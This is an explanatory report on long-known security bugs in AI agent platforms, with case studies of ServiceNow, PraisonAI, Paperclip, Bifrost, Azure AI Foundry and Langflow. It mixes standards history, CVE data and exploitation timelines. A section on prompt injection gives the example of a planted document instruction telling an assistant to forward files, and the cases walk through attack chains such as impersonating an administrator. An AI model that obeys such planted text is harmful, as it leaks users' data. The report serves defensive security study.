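# Old Security Bugs in New AI Agent Platforms

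## What is a classic security bug, and what is an agent platform?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending a message, and ordinary software carries them out. The agent platform is the software around the model. It includes the libraries developers use to build agents, the gateways that receive users' messages, the connectors to outside tools, the registries of add-ons and the control panels where administrators change settings. A classic security bug is a type of flaw that programmers have known how to avoid for decades. In 2025 and 2026 security researchers found many flaws in agent platforms, and a good part of them were classic bugs. Some products shipped with the same secret key in every copy, and others left a powerful function open to anyone who could reach it over a network.

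MITRE, a US nonprofit, runs two public catalogues used to name such flaws. CVE numbers individual vulnerabilities in particular products, while CWE numbers types of weakness, such as "missing authentication". CWE turned twenty in 2026 and listed 956 weaknesses after its October release, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

### Three rules from 1975

These flaws break rules that are older than either catalogue. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains how a shared computer can restrict each user to what they are allowed to see and do. Its first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, lists eight design principles, three of which matter most for agent platforms.

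Fail-safe defaults, which programmers now usually call secure defaults, means that nobody has access until someone grants it. The argument for this rule is that it makes mistakes easier to notice. A legitimate user mistakenly left off a list of who may enter will complain, but if a stranger is left off a list of who may not enter, normal use may never reveal the mistake. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* compares the rule to a store's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to come in.

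Complete mediation means that the software checks every access to every object, including during startup, recovery and maintenance. It requires two separate checks. Authentication verifies who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that person or program is allowed to make it.

Least privilege means that every program and user has only the permissions needed for the job. It mainly limits the damage after something else has gone wrong.

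### The old flaws

A hardcoded credential (CWE-798) is a password or secret key written into a product, so every copy shares it. Anyone who extracts it from one copy can get into all the others. MITRE's *CWE-798* lists worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves, among the possible results. The usual fix is to make each customer set a unique password or key at first login. Christey and Martin (2007) analyzed CVE reports from 2001 to 2006 for MITRE and found that default and hardcoded passwords appeared regularly in the notices of closed-source operating system vendors. In 2005 they were still among the ten most common bug types in those notices.

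Missing authentication (CWE-306) means that software lets anyone use a sensitive function without checking who they are. The catalogue has included it since July 2006. In one common case, which MITRE's *CWE-306* describes, developers require a login on the main network connection but leave another one open because they assume that only logged-in programs will use it. Missing authorization (CWE-862) is a related bug in which the software may know who is making a request but never checks whether that person is allowed to make it. Any employee with an account could then delete a colleague's files, for example. MITRE gave this bug its own number in 2011, though the 1975 rule already covers it.

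Injection is a flaw in which input meant as data runs as code or as a command. It typically arises when a program builds a command by pasting in a user's text. If the text contains characters with a special meaning, the computer treats part of it as an instruction. The main forms are command injection (CWE-77, or CWE-78 for operating system commands), code injection (CWE-94) and SQL injection (CWE-89), which targets databases. In a CVE tally from October 2002, unquoted special characters, including SQL injection, were the fourth most common type of vulnerability, with 155 cases (CVE, 2002).

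Three more flaws also come from handling outside input carelessly:

- Path traversal (CWE-22): a file name supplied from outside leads the program out of the folder it should stay in. The 2002 tally had a category for this too.
- Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502): programs often save complex data as a string of bytes and rebuild it later, and some formats can run code during the rebuilding. A program that rebuilds data from a stranger may therefore run the stranger's code. The CWE list has carried this weakness since its first drafts in the mid-2000s.
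- Server-side request forgery, or SSRF (CWE-918): a server fetches a web address that an outsider supplied without checking where it leads, which can give the outsider a way to reach internal systems. This is the youngest of the group, with a CWE number since 2013.

The flaws break the 1975 rules in different ways. Missing authentication and missing authorization directly violate complete mediation. A hardcoded credential is checked, but it cannot identify anyone because every customer has the same one, so a product that ships with one is open by default. Injection, path traversal, deserialization and SSRF are primarily coding errors, and the damage they do depends on how well the program follows least privilege. Injected code runs with the program's permissions, which may cover one folder or the whole machine.

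### One request through an agent platform

Imagine a company that gives its staff an assistant for booking meetings and reading files. Dana, in accounts, types: "Book an hour with Priya on Thursday and attach the latest budget." The request passes through these layers:

1. The control panel comes into play before Dana types anything. There an administrator connects the assistant to the company's calendar and file store and enters the credentials for both. Only administrators should be able to open it, and each installation should generate its own secrets.
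2. The gateway receives Dana's message from the chat application. Authentication belongs here, along with a check that Dana may use the assistant at all. The gateway should also pass Dana's identity along, because later layers need it.
3. The agent framework, a library or application for building agents (Langflow and LangGraph are examples), assembles the prompt. This is the text that goes to the model: the company's instructions, Dana's request and a description of the available tools. The framework should keep text from outside clearly apart from the company's instructions.
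4. The model replies with text that names an action, for example a search for a free hour on Thursday. No security check should depend on this step. The reply is a proposal, and the rest of the platform should handle it as untrusted input.
5. The framework reads the reply and turns it into an operation. It should accept only tools on an approved list, and it should pass the details along as plain data, never as code to run.
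6. Tool servers do the work. These are programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. The calendar server should check that the request comes from the company's own assistant and that Dana may see Priya's calendar. The file server should check that Dana may open the budget and that the path stays inside the shared folder.
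7. A skill may shape the result. Skills are add-on packages of instructions, sometimes with code, and this company has installed one with its rules for booking meeting rooms. Someone should vet a skill before installing it, and its code should run only after a permission check.

The budget's text then goes back into the prompt, so the check in the third step applies again, this time to words Dana did not write. Finally, the assistant replies that the meeting is in the calendar.

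Such platforms are easy to get wrong because they need so many checks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, audited the source code of OpenClaw, an assistant that people install on their own computers, and reduced the checks to five questions. Is this text safe to place among trusted instructions? Is this argument safe to execute? Does the action stay within its limits? Is this web address or log entry safe to send out? May this caller use this function? The platform can be unsafe even when each part works correctly, for instance if a skill's setup code runs before the permission check.

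Zhang and colleagues also point out that agent libraries and complete agents differ in who decides what the agent may access. With a library, the developer supplies the surrounding application and chooses its permissions. OpenClaw and similar agents arrive complete, and every stage inside them runs with all the permissions of the user who starts them. This clearly departs from least privilege, and nothing inside the agent contains a fault in one part. The company in the example avoids this only if its administrator gives each tool server its own narrow credential.

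### Prompt injection

One weakness in agents, prompt injection, is new. It occurs when a model treats text it was given as material as an instruction. Suppose a supplier's document in the shared folder contains a sentence telling the assistant to forward other files. When Dana asks for a summary, the model may follow that instruction. MITRE added prompt injection to its list of weaknesses in November 2024 as CWE-1427 and classified it as a kind of command injection.

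Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but the same fix does not work for both. A programmer can stop SQL injection by sending the query and the data to the database separately, so that the database never reads the data as a query. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and MITRE's *CWE-1427* says the model often has no way to tell them apart. The entry rates cleaning the input as highly effective, which looks optimistic for agents. In MITRE's example, the application expects two catalogue numbers, so code can reject everything else, but an assistant that reads documents has to accept any text.

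An attacker can exploit the old flaws without fooling the model. For example, a stranger who finds a control panel without a login can use it, and a better model would not help. An assistant with every old flaw repaired can still follow a planted instruction and misuse its legitimate access.

Prompt injection often combines with old flaws because it lets an outsider influence what the model proposes, and an old flaw lets a bad proposal do more than the designer intended. In one MITRE example, planted text made a framework's service fetch arbitrary web addresses, which is SSRF. In another, it led to code injection in a database tool. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a listing from Luxembourg's computer incident response center, puts a recent flaw in Kiro Web, an Amazon service that hosts coding agents, under both operating system command injection and prompt injection. The service did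 not properly neutralize content that the agent repeated back to the user, and with certain models an outsider could use this to run commands in a subscriber's workspace. Amazon fixed the flaw by October 30, 2026, and customers had nothing to install.

MITRE's catalogue reflects the same mixture. Of the 17 entries in its *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* (April 2026), only four, including prompt injection, concern AI technology itself. The other thirteen are general weaknesses, such as path traversal, injection, deserialization, missing authorization and SSRF. Hardcoded credentials and missing authentication are not on the list, which is surprising given how agent platforms have failed.

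### Advisories, CVEs and what a count can show

When someone reports a flaw, the software's maintainers usually publish an advisory, a public notice that describes the vulnerability, the affected versions and the fix. Most advisories carry a CVE number. Whoever publishes the CVE record can attach one or more CWE numbers to identify the underlying weakness. If they do not, the US cybersecurity agency CISA or analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database may add them later.

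A CVSS score rates how severe a flaw could be on a scale from 0 to 10. An analyst describes the flaw using a fixed set of attributes, such as whether an attacker needs an account, and a formula converts them into the score. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers are known to have used, and each entry links to a CVE record.

These measures can differ sharply. Each year MITRE ranks weakness types by how common and how severe they are. Its latest ranking, the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (MITRE, 2025), covers software of every kind and started from 39,080 CVE records published between June 2024 and June 2025. The table shows where the old flaws rank and how many CVEs of each type MITRE counted in the KEV catalogue.

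| Flaw type | CWE number | Rank in 2025 | CVEs in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 89 | 2 | 4 |
| Missing authorization | 862 | 4 | 0 |
| Path traversal | 22 | 6 | 10 |
| Operating system command injection | 78 | 9 | 20 |
| Code injection | 94 | 10 | 7 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 502 | 15 | 11 |
| Missing authentication | 306 | 21 | 11 |
| Server-side request forgery | 918 | 22 | 0 |
| Command injection (general) | 77 | 23 | 2 |
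| Hardcoded credentials | 798 | outside the top 25 | not listed |

Missing authorization ranks fourth but has no known exploited cases in the set, while missing authentication ranks twenty-first and has eleven. A count of CVEs is therefore weak evidence of which flaws attackers prefer.

Security advisories also have no field for whether a language model was involved in a flaw. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 advisories from the code-hosting site GitHub that mentioned language model components. They had to search by keyword and then review 133 software packages by hand, and 33 of those turned out to have nothing to do with language models. Any published total for "AI vulnerabilities" depends on similar choices about what to search for and what to count. The researchers found no new class of coding weakness, and most advisories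 fitted existing CWE types, mainly injection and deserialization.

A CVE shows that someone found and reported a particular flaw in particular versions of a product. It doesn't show how many flaws remain, and a product with many CVEs may simply have had more people searching it. Christey and Martin saw this with cross-site request forgery, which lets one website trigger actions on another where the user is logged in. It made up less than 0.1% of CVEs in 2006, yet professional testers regularly found it in their contract work. Christey and Martin expected reports to increase significantly if researchers began to look for it, and it is third in the 2025 ranking.

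## Have hardcoded credentials and missing logins come back?

Yes, both flaws have appeared in the products of large companies as well as in small open-source projects, though "come back" may be the wrong phrase, since default passwords never disappeared from ordinary software. Between October 2025 and September 2026, researchers found that ServiceNow had given every customer the same secret, and that PraisonAI, Paperclip, Bifrost and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry had left powerful functions open to outsiders. Five products can't show how common the problem is, but they do show how it gets into a new platform. ServiceNow's case is the most useful because the researcher who found the flaw published every step, including how two minor faults became a serious one.

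### One secret for every ServiceNow customer

ServiceNow sells software that large organizations use to handle internal requests, such as orders for equipment and calls for IT support. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, is older than its AI agents and much more limited, because it can only follow paths that a developer has written. When an employee types a message, the software works out what they want and starts a matching "topic", a fixed workflow for one task, such as resetting a password or filing a ticket.

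Employees can also use the chatbot from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. An interface, the Virtual Agent API, carries their messages in from outside. For each outside connection ServiceNow keeps a record, the provider, whose settings answer two questions:

- Does the message come from the real connector? The provider may hold a fixed secret that works as the connector's password.
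- Which employee wrote it? A feature named auto-linking can match the person on Slack to a ServiceNow account. The rest of the conversation then runs with that account's permissions.

When ServiceNow introduced AI agents, it extended this older interface to them. Its Now Assist AI Agents application added new providers that let outside agents talk to inside ones. Aaron Costello, chief of security research at the security company AppOmni, found two faults in these providers. AppOmni published his account and named the flaw BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420).

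One fault was a hardcoded credential. The new providers came with the same unchanging secret in every customer's installation, so anyone who learned it could send messages to the chatbot of any customer where those providers were active.

The other fault was in account linking. Once a caller had presented the shared secret, the provider connected them to whichever account matched the email address they supplied, without asking for a password or a second factor, such as a code from a phone app. An email address doesn't prove identity, because colleagues, customers and strangers may all know it. Costello assumes that ServiceNow wanted to give users a smooth experience with no login prompt.

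### Why the researcher rated the two faults low

Costello judged the risk from these two faults alone to be "relatively minimal". The secret by itself gave a caller no privileges, because Virtual Agent still treated them as an unknown outsider. Adding an employee's email address let the caller act as that employee, but only in conversation with a chatbot that followed fixed topics.

The worst use Costello found was phishing. Some organizations let the chatbot hand a conversation over to human support staff, so an outsider could send the staff a request that seemed to come from a trusted colleague. But the staff's replies went to a preset address that the outsider did not control.

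This rating presumably applies to the standard product. A company that had written its own topic for a sensitive task, such as changing bank details, could have been at greater risk, because the conversation ran with the impersonated employee's permissions.

### What a record-creating agent added

ServiceNow had built a separate interface for outside agents that required a ServiceNow account. The software then converted each request into the format of the older chatbot interface and put it in that interface's queue. Both interfaces led to an internal topic that started AI agents, but the older one did not require an account. MITRE's entry on missing authentication describes the same mistake.

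An agent could run if it was active and the account making the request had the right permissions, as an impersonated administrator's did. According to Costello, people generally believed that an administrator first had to deploy the agent to a channel with the AI features turned on.

The outsider's next steps depended on which agents existed. ServiceNow shipped example agents with the application, including one for managing records that could create a record in any table. ServiceNow stores user accounts and role assignments as records. Costello showed that an outsider who knew an administrator's email address could have the agent create a new account and give it the administrator role. The outsider could then log in as an administrator.

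The agent's tool for creating records ran in a supervised mode, so the agent asked for confirmation before each change, but the person it asked was the impersonator. Human confirmation does not stop an impersonator unless the software verifies who is confirming.

The attack worked without fooling the model. The agent received a plain request from someone the platform had identified as an administrator, and it used a tool it had permission to use. A more careful model might have hesitated to create a new administrator, but creating accounts is part of an administrator's normal work.

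Several changes could have broken the chain. With a different secret for each customer, an attacker would have had to steal each secret separately, but could still have used a stolen one to impersonate anyone at that company. Removing the record agent would have made the flaw minor again, but only until a customer built an agent with similar powers. Costello prefers requiring a second factor during linking, which would have stopped the impersonation itself. That seems right, because it repairs the check that failed instead of limiting the damage afterward.

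Single sign-on, where employees log in once through a central company service, would not have been enough because the chatbot interface did not go through it. Costello points out that an agent with such broad powers could also have opened another way in. Costello told TechInformed that the danger grows with the number of agents a company has built for powerful or sensitive work, including those no longer in use.

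### The fix and the CVE record

Costello reported the flaw on October 23, 2025, and ServiceNow acknowledged it the same day. A week later, on October 30, the company repaired it, emailed customers and published a notice crediting Costello and AppOmni. It replaced the providers' credentials and removed the record agent. According to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*, the repair reached most ServiceNow-hosted installations that day, while customers who ran the software themselves received updates to install.

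ServiceNow's CVE record followed on January 12, 2026, 74 days after the repair. Its summary, available in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), is much more cautious than AppOmni's account. ServiceNow wrote that an unauthenticated user could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. The summary leaves out the shared secret, the email addresses, the record agent and administrator takeover, although takeover follows if the impersonated user is an administrator.

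The two versions are compatible, since ServiceNow described the faulty check and AppOmni described how far it let an attacker get. AppOmni had a reason to emphasize the worst outcome because it sells a product that protects ServiceNow's agents, and it called BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability anyone had found. Costello told TechInformed that all ServiceNow customers were at risk, but the technical account supports that claim only for customers who had the AI application installed with the new providers active.

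ServiceNow scored the flaw 9.3, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 9.8 under an older version of CVSS. ServiceNow classified it as CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges. That classification is defensible, because an example agent did not need to create records in every table. But a search of CVE records for hardcoded credentials (CWE-798) would miss this flaw, even though the product gave all its customers the same secret.

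ServiceNow told CyberScoop that it had no evidence of exploitation before the October fix, and CISA recorded none on January 14, 2026. Attacks could still have gone unnoticed, because Costello told TechInformed that the conversation logs do not show whether the user who started a conversation was an impostor. An investigator would have to look for other signs, such as an administrator working from an unfamiliar network address or a new account with an outside email address.

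The CVE data also includes an EPSS score, which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. On November 8, 2026, this flaw's score was 53%, higher than about 99% of others. The score is not evidence that anyone has exploited the flaw, which can only harm installations that still lack the update. But it suggests that customers who run the software themselves should not consider the problem resolved.

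### Four platforms that left the door open

ServiceNow had a login, though a weak one. The table lists four other agent platforms where the login was missing, off by default or open to anyone who signed up.

| Platform and flaw | Missing check | State as shipped | CVSS | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PraisonAI, CVE-2026-44338 | Who is listing or starting agents | Login off, set in the code | 7.3 | Version 4.6.34, between May 1 and May 8, 2026 |
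| Paperclip, CVE-2026-41679 | Whether someone else approved a new user's access | Anyone could sign up, with no email check | 10.0 | Version 2026.416.0, out by August 5, 2026 |
| Bifrost, CVE-2026-90898 | Who is changing the gateway's settings | Management login off | 9.8 | Version 2.1.0, out by September 22, 2026 |
| Azure AI Foundry, CVE-2026-85889 | Who is calling a critical function | No login on that function | 10.0 | Microsoft's own servers, by September 17, 2026 |

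All four flaws had fixes by the time they became widely known. The maintainers' response times are harder to establish, because the public accounts give the date of each fix but not the date the flaw was reported.

PraisonAI, an open-source agent framework with a long list of advisories, included an older server program through which other software could list a user's agents and start their work. The program had a function for checking callers, but its developers had hardcoded the setting that controlled the check to "off", which made the function approve everyone. The maintainers' advisory, in GCVE's *GHSA-6RMH-7XCM-CPXJ* (2026), states that the protected functions "fail open by design", the opposite of the 1975 rule of fail-safe defaults. The flaw affected versions 2.5.6 to 4.6.33, and CraftedSignal's *PraisonAI Legacy API Server Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-44338)* (2026) notes that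 4.6.33 was still the current release on May 1.

GitHub reserved the CVE number on May 5 and published the record on May 8, with the fix already out (GCVE, 2026). Michael Clark of the security company Sysdig watched for attacks and reports in *CVE-2026-44338* (2026) that someone was probing for the flaw less than four hours after disclosure. The scanner only tested whether the missing login let it in, and Sysdig did not see it start any agent's work (The Hacker News, 2026). Even so, few users update their software within four hours of an advisory.

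OSV's *GHSA-6rmh-7xcm-cpxj* (2026) rates the severity at 7.3, assuming that the damage would be limited. In practice, the damage depends on what the user's agents can do. An agent that summarizes news might cost its owner some model fees, while one that can run commands could do much more damage. On June 29, another advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-465* (2026), covered a server that PraisonAI's deployment command generates. People who followed the quick-start instructions got a server with its login off. This advisory rates the possible damage as high and the severity as 9.8. The same default thus received two scores 2.5 points apart, which is a good reason not to rely on small differences between CVSS scores.

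Paperclip manages teams of agents, and its developers promote it as a platform for companies with no human staff. *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* (Mascellino, 2026) describes three flaws in it that the security company Oasis Security published on August 4, 2026. In the most serious one, Paperclip required a login, but anybody could create an account without confirming an email address. The new user could then request a more powerful credential and approve the request themselves. With that credential, they could import a "company" of agents, including one that ran a command on the server. Paperclip allowed only its top administrators to create a company directly, but its permission check was weaker when a user imported one.

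Oasis also found several functions with no access check, which exposed internal data and documentation (severity 8.3). The remaining flaw was in the mode that developers use on their own computers. In this mode, Paperclip treated every request as coming from an administrator, on the assumption that only the developer's own programs could reach it. But a malicious web page could send requests to Paperclip through the developer's browser (severity 9.6). The maintainers fixed all three flaws. If the version number 2026.416.0 is a date, as it seems to be, they fixed the most serious one in mid-April, more than three months before the public learned of it.

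Bifrost is an open-source gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to more than 20 language model providers, and it stores the company's access key for each one. Its management functions had a login, but it was off by default. The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026) reports that an outsider could therefore register a new tool server and choose the program the gateway would run to start it. This exposed all the stored keys.

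A Bifrost user's exposure depended on how they had installed it. The plain program accepted management requests only from the same machine, so leaving the login off by default was tolerable. The official Docker image, a ready-made package that many people use to run software on servers, had the same default but listened on every network connection. If the operator opened its port to the network, anyone who could reach that port could manage Bifrost without logging in.

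The security company JFrog had disclosed a related flaw on September 6 (CVE-2026-86242, severity 8.1) that let an outsider make the gateway load a plugin from the web. Bifrost 2.0.0 fixed that flaw, but outsiders could still register tool servers until version 2.1.0. Both flaws arose because management functions required no login by default. According to The Hacker News, version 2.1.0 rejects requests to register tool servers from callers who have not logged in, but the article mentions no change to the default. If new installations still leave management functions open without a login, the next sensitive function added may have the same problem. JFrog advises operators whose management functions were exposed to assume they have been breached and to replace their keys.

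Azure AI Foundry is Microsoft's cloud platform for building, running and managing AI applications and agents. On September 17, 2026, Microsoft published a notice saying that a critical function lacked authentication, which let an outsider gain higher privileges over a network. Its one-sentence explanation, quoted in The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches CVSS 10.0 Azure AI Foundry Flaw Enabling Unauthorized Privilege Escalation* (2026), does not identify the function. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-85889* (2026) copies the scoring data from the CVE record, which explain the maximum severity score. An attacker needed no account and no help from a user, the attack was not complex, and the possible damage extended beyond the faulty component. Microsoft credited the researcher Rémy Marot with the discovery and had no evidence of exploitation.

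Microsoft had published similar flaws earlier in the year:

- In April it disclosed an authorization flaw in Foundry, also with a severity of 10.0, according to Lutra Security's *Azure AI Foundry Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026).
- The same month it disclosed missing authentication in its Azure tool server, with a severity of 7.5, as STAR Labs' *Azure MCP Server* (2026) shows.
- In May it disclosed weak access control in agents that customers had published from Foundry, in Microsoft's *Azure AI Foundry Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026).
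- On September 3 it disclosed missing authentication in its Azure AI Language service, with a severity of 10.0, according to Lutra Security's *Azure AI Language Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026).

This is a poor run for a company with a large and experienced security staff, so inexperience cannot be the whole explanation for such bugs. It is weaker evidence of whether Microsoft's AI products are worse than its others. The Hacker News reports that the company patched 974 vulnerabilities across its products in a single September release, a record. Microsoft also publishes CVEs for cloud flaws that it has already fixed. A cloud provider that fixed such flaws without disclosing them would appear to have fewer.

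### Four kinds of login failure

These cases involve four different mistakes, and some products made more than one of them.

When all copies share one secret, as in ServiceNow, the login still works, but it can't distinguish one customer's connector from another's or detect when a stranger is using the secret.

The login check is missing from Azure AI Foundry and from some of Paperclip's functions. There is no setting to turn on, so the developers have to write the check.

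PraisonAI and Bifrost both made the mistake of leaving login off by default. The login check already exists, so turning it on is technically easy, but doing so makes the product less convenient to start using. It also breaks existing installations whose owners never set a password, which may be why a project would rather block individual functions than change the default.

Some logins accept evidence that does not establish a user's identity or permission. ServiceNow accepted an email address. Paperclip accepted a user's approval of their own request, and in its local mode it accepted any request that came from the same computer. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which helps engineers investigate faults in their systems, accepted users from any organization with a Microsoft account system. Researchers at Enclave AI disclosed this flaw in April 2026, as Spcnet.it's *CVE-2026-32173* (2026) explains.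 Because the login did not check that users belonged to the right organization, an outsider could watch another customer's commands and credentials as they appeared.

### What customers could have noticed

A disabled login is the easiest of these problems to notice. Anyone who opened Bifrost's management functions from another computer would have seen no password prompt. Operators could also turn the login on without waiting for a new version, and could keep the management functions off open networks. PraisonAI's users had a harder time because the setting was in the program's code. In both cases, users had to think of checking, and they had little reason to do so when the product worked smoothly. That is why Saltzer and Schroeder wanted safe defaults.

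Paperclip's users could have noticed that sign-up was open and that nobody had to confirm an email address. The self-approval was harder to notice, and finding the weaker check on imports would have required reading the source code. The code was public, so a company with security staff could have found the flaw, as Oasis did, but small teams that install a free tool rarely do this kind of review.

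A ServiceNow customer had almost no chance of discovering the shared secret. Each customer saw a provider with a credential in it, as the design required, and only a comparison between two customers would have revealed the match. The weak linking was easier to find because the type of linking is a setting on the provider, where customers can require a second factor. An administrator who reviewed the new providers could have changed the setting, though Costello warns that the script behind it must also carry out the check. But customers had not created these providers and may not have known they existed.

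Azure AI Foundry's customers could not have noticed the flaw in advance, because the faulty function ran on Microsoft's servers, where they could neither inspect nor repair it. One advantage of this arrangement is that Microsoft updates its cloud services continuously, often without any action by customers (Microsoft, 2026). No Foundry customer was left with an old version, as some PraisonAI and Bifrost users surely were. But cloud customers have to rely on the provider, or on an outside researcher such as Marot, to find a missing login before an attacker does.

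## Why do agent frameworks keep running code sent by strangers?

Agent frameworks keep running strangers' code mostly because they exist to run code, and their developers have often failed to restrict who may supply it. A missing login on a program that runs any Python it receives can give an attacker control of the whole server, while the same mistake on a calendar program exposes the calendar. Langflow is the clearest case. Its maintainers repeatedly fixed flaws of this kind between April 2025 and October 2026, and researchers kept finding new ones.

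### Why a workflow builder runs Python

Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents by dragging boxes onto a canvas and joining them with lines. One box might receive a chat message, another might search a set of documents, and a third might pass both to a language model. Langflow calls the boxes components and the finished drawing a flow. The project belongs to IBM, which acquired it with the database company DataStax. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, reports that Langflow has 153,000 stars on GitHub.

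Each component is a short Python program. The ready-made ones handle common tasks, but not every company's database or file format, so the editor also lets users see and change a component's code. The Langflow server then runs the changed code. This feature is reasonable, since without it users would have to abandon the tool as soon as they needed something unusual.

In Langflow, anyone who can supply a component's code can do whatever the server program can do, which usually includes reading the keys for the company's model providers and databases. Langflow's security therefore depends heavily on who may supply code and on whether every part of the program enforces that restriction.

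### A login check on one entry point

Early versions of Langflow checked user-written code by passing it to Python's execution command, and they did not require a login to do this. A stranger who could reach the server could therefore run programs on it. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) dates the public record of the flaw to April 7, 2025, and gives it a severity score of 9.8. CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalogue on May 5, 2025, and told federal agencies to act by May 26. Trent's *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (2026) reports that attackers also used it in ransomware campaigns.

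Version 1.3.0 fixed the flaw by adding a login check to that function. It left the step that executed the code unchanged, so any other function that led to that step needed its own check.

### The entry point that had to stay public

A Langflow user can share a chatbot through a public link, and visitors need no account to talk to it. Ori Lahav, a researcher at the security company Rubrik, sent a short greeting to such a chatbot and noticed that the browser's request was about 50 kilobytes long. *Breaking AI Orchestration, Part 1* (Lahav, 2026) explains that the browser was sending the full definition of the flow along with the greeting, including the Python code of every component, and the server ran the definition it received. The developers had reused a mechanism from the editor, where sending the whole flow makes sense because the user may have just changed it. On a public page, it let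 any visitor decide what code the server would run.

Lahav's team reported this on February 8, 2026. Another researcher, Aviral Srivastava, reported the same behavior on February 26, and the maintainers published an advisory on March 17 as CVE-2026-33017. Lahav's report received a separate number, CVE-2026-48519. The two CVEs appear to describe the same mistake, so a tally of CVEs would count it twice.

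The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* quotes Srivastava as saying that the 2025 remedy, a login requirement, would break the entire public flows feature, because it exists to serve people without accounts. His solution was to stop the public function from accepting flow definitions and have it run only the copy stored on the server, so that visitors could still chat but could no longer supply code.

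This repair is better than a login check, even where a login would be possible. The original function let every caller both use a flow and rewrite it, but visitors only needed to use it. Once the ability to rewrite flows is removed, a later mistake in the login code can't expose it. Removing it also follows the 1975 rule of least privilege more closely than any check on the caller's identity could.

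### Which version fixed it

In the days after the advisory, users found conflicting information about which version of Langflow fixed the bug. The release notes mentioned a fix in version 1.8.2, and both the US National Vulnerability Database and GitHub's advisory database listed that version as safe. The maintainers' own advisory listed 1.9.0, which had not yet been officially released. Someone asked the project for a Docker image of 1.8.2 to upgrade to, and the maintainers supplied one.

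In *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, Engelberg and Ouzan (2026) of JFrog report that they could not find the fix among the code changes in Langflow 1.8.2, so they tried a public exploit against that version's Python package and Docker image. The exploit worked on both, but a development build of 1.9.0 blocked it. The maintainers confirmed the result and quickly corrected the list of affected versions. OSV's *CVE-2026-33017* now lists 1.9.0 as the fixed version.

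According to Lahav's timeline, the maintainers fixed the flaw on March 13, four days before the advisory. But they didn't release the fixed version, 1.9.0, until April 14, according to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026). CISA had added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on March 25 and given federal agencies until April 8 to fix it. On April 8, an agency could install a development build, cut off access to the server or stop using Langflow, but no official release contained the fix. Users who had upgraded to 1.8.2 in March were still exposed but had reason to think they were safe, which left them worse off than users who knew they were exposed.

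### Twenty hours

Within hours of the advisory, researchers at Sysdig set up decoy servers running vulnerable copies of Langflow across several cloud providers and regions. Nobody had a legitimate reason to contact these servers, so the researchers could treat almost any incoming request as a probe or an attack. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that the advisory appeared at 20:05 UTC on March 17 and the first attempt to exploit the flaw arrived about 20 hours later, at 16:04 the next day.

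No exploit code was public on GitHub at that point. The advisory named the faulty function and explained how code reached it, and Sysdig concluded that this was enough for attackers to write an exploit. The maintainers probably could not have avoided this entirely, because users need some detail to judge their exposure, and in an open-source project the fix itself shows where the flaw was. But they could have had a finished release ready before publishing the advisory.

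Over 48 hours, six internet addresses tried to exploit the flaw on the decoys. Four sent identical code within about 35 minutes, and the code only confirmed that a server was vulnerable. The other two used custom scripts to look through files, and one collected the server's stored settings, where Langflow operators usually keep database passwords and access keys. Both addresses sent data to the same outside server. Sysdig thinks one operator was probably behind the first four addresses and another behind the last two.

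The study is limited because Sysdig sells software that detects such attacks, and because it set up its decoys after the advisory, too late to record earlier attacks. The keys that attackers took came from these decoys, so the thefts show what attackers wanted but not how many real companies lost anything. The main result is still solid, because Sysdig logged the requests itself and the time between the advisory and the first recorded attack is easy to calculate. Sysdig estimates that organizations take a median of about 20 days to install a patch. Even a company that usually patches quickly would have been too slow in this case, and there was no official patch to install.

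### What came after the fix

Later flaws led to the same result in other ways. The table covers six flaws that let outsiders or ordinary users run code on a Langflow server.

| Flaw | How the code got in | Fixed in | In KEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | The function for checking code had no login | 1.3.0 | May 5, 2025 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Public chatbots accepted a new flow definition from the visitor | 1.9.0 | March 25, 2026 |
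| CVE-2026-9198 | Automatic login treated any caller as an administrator | 1.10.1 | August 4, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-13448 | A list of forbidden components was incomplete | 1.10.2 | No |
| CVE-2026-19298 | An administrators-only rule did not cover every entry point | 1.11.3 | No |
| CVE-2026-110186 | A caller without an account could run code by way of the MCP tool listing | 1.13.0 | No |

CVE-2026-9198 let attackers bypass the 2025 fix. Langflow has an automatic login setting, meant for developers working alone, that signs users in as administrators without a password, and it was on by default. Intruder's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026) explains that a server with this setting gave an administrator's session to any caller on the network. A caller with such a session passed the login check that version 1.3.0 had added to the code-checking function. The affected versions run from 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, so the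 check presumably never did much to protect servers that kept the default and were open to a network. Lahav's team had reviewed Langflow's login code and found no fault in it, which shows that a correct check can fail because of a setting elsewhere.

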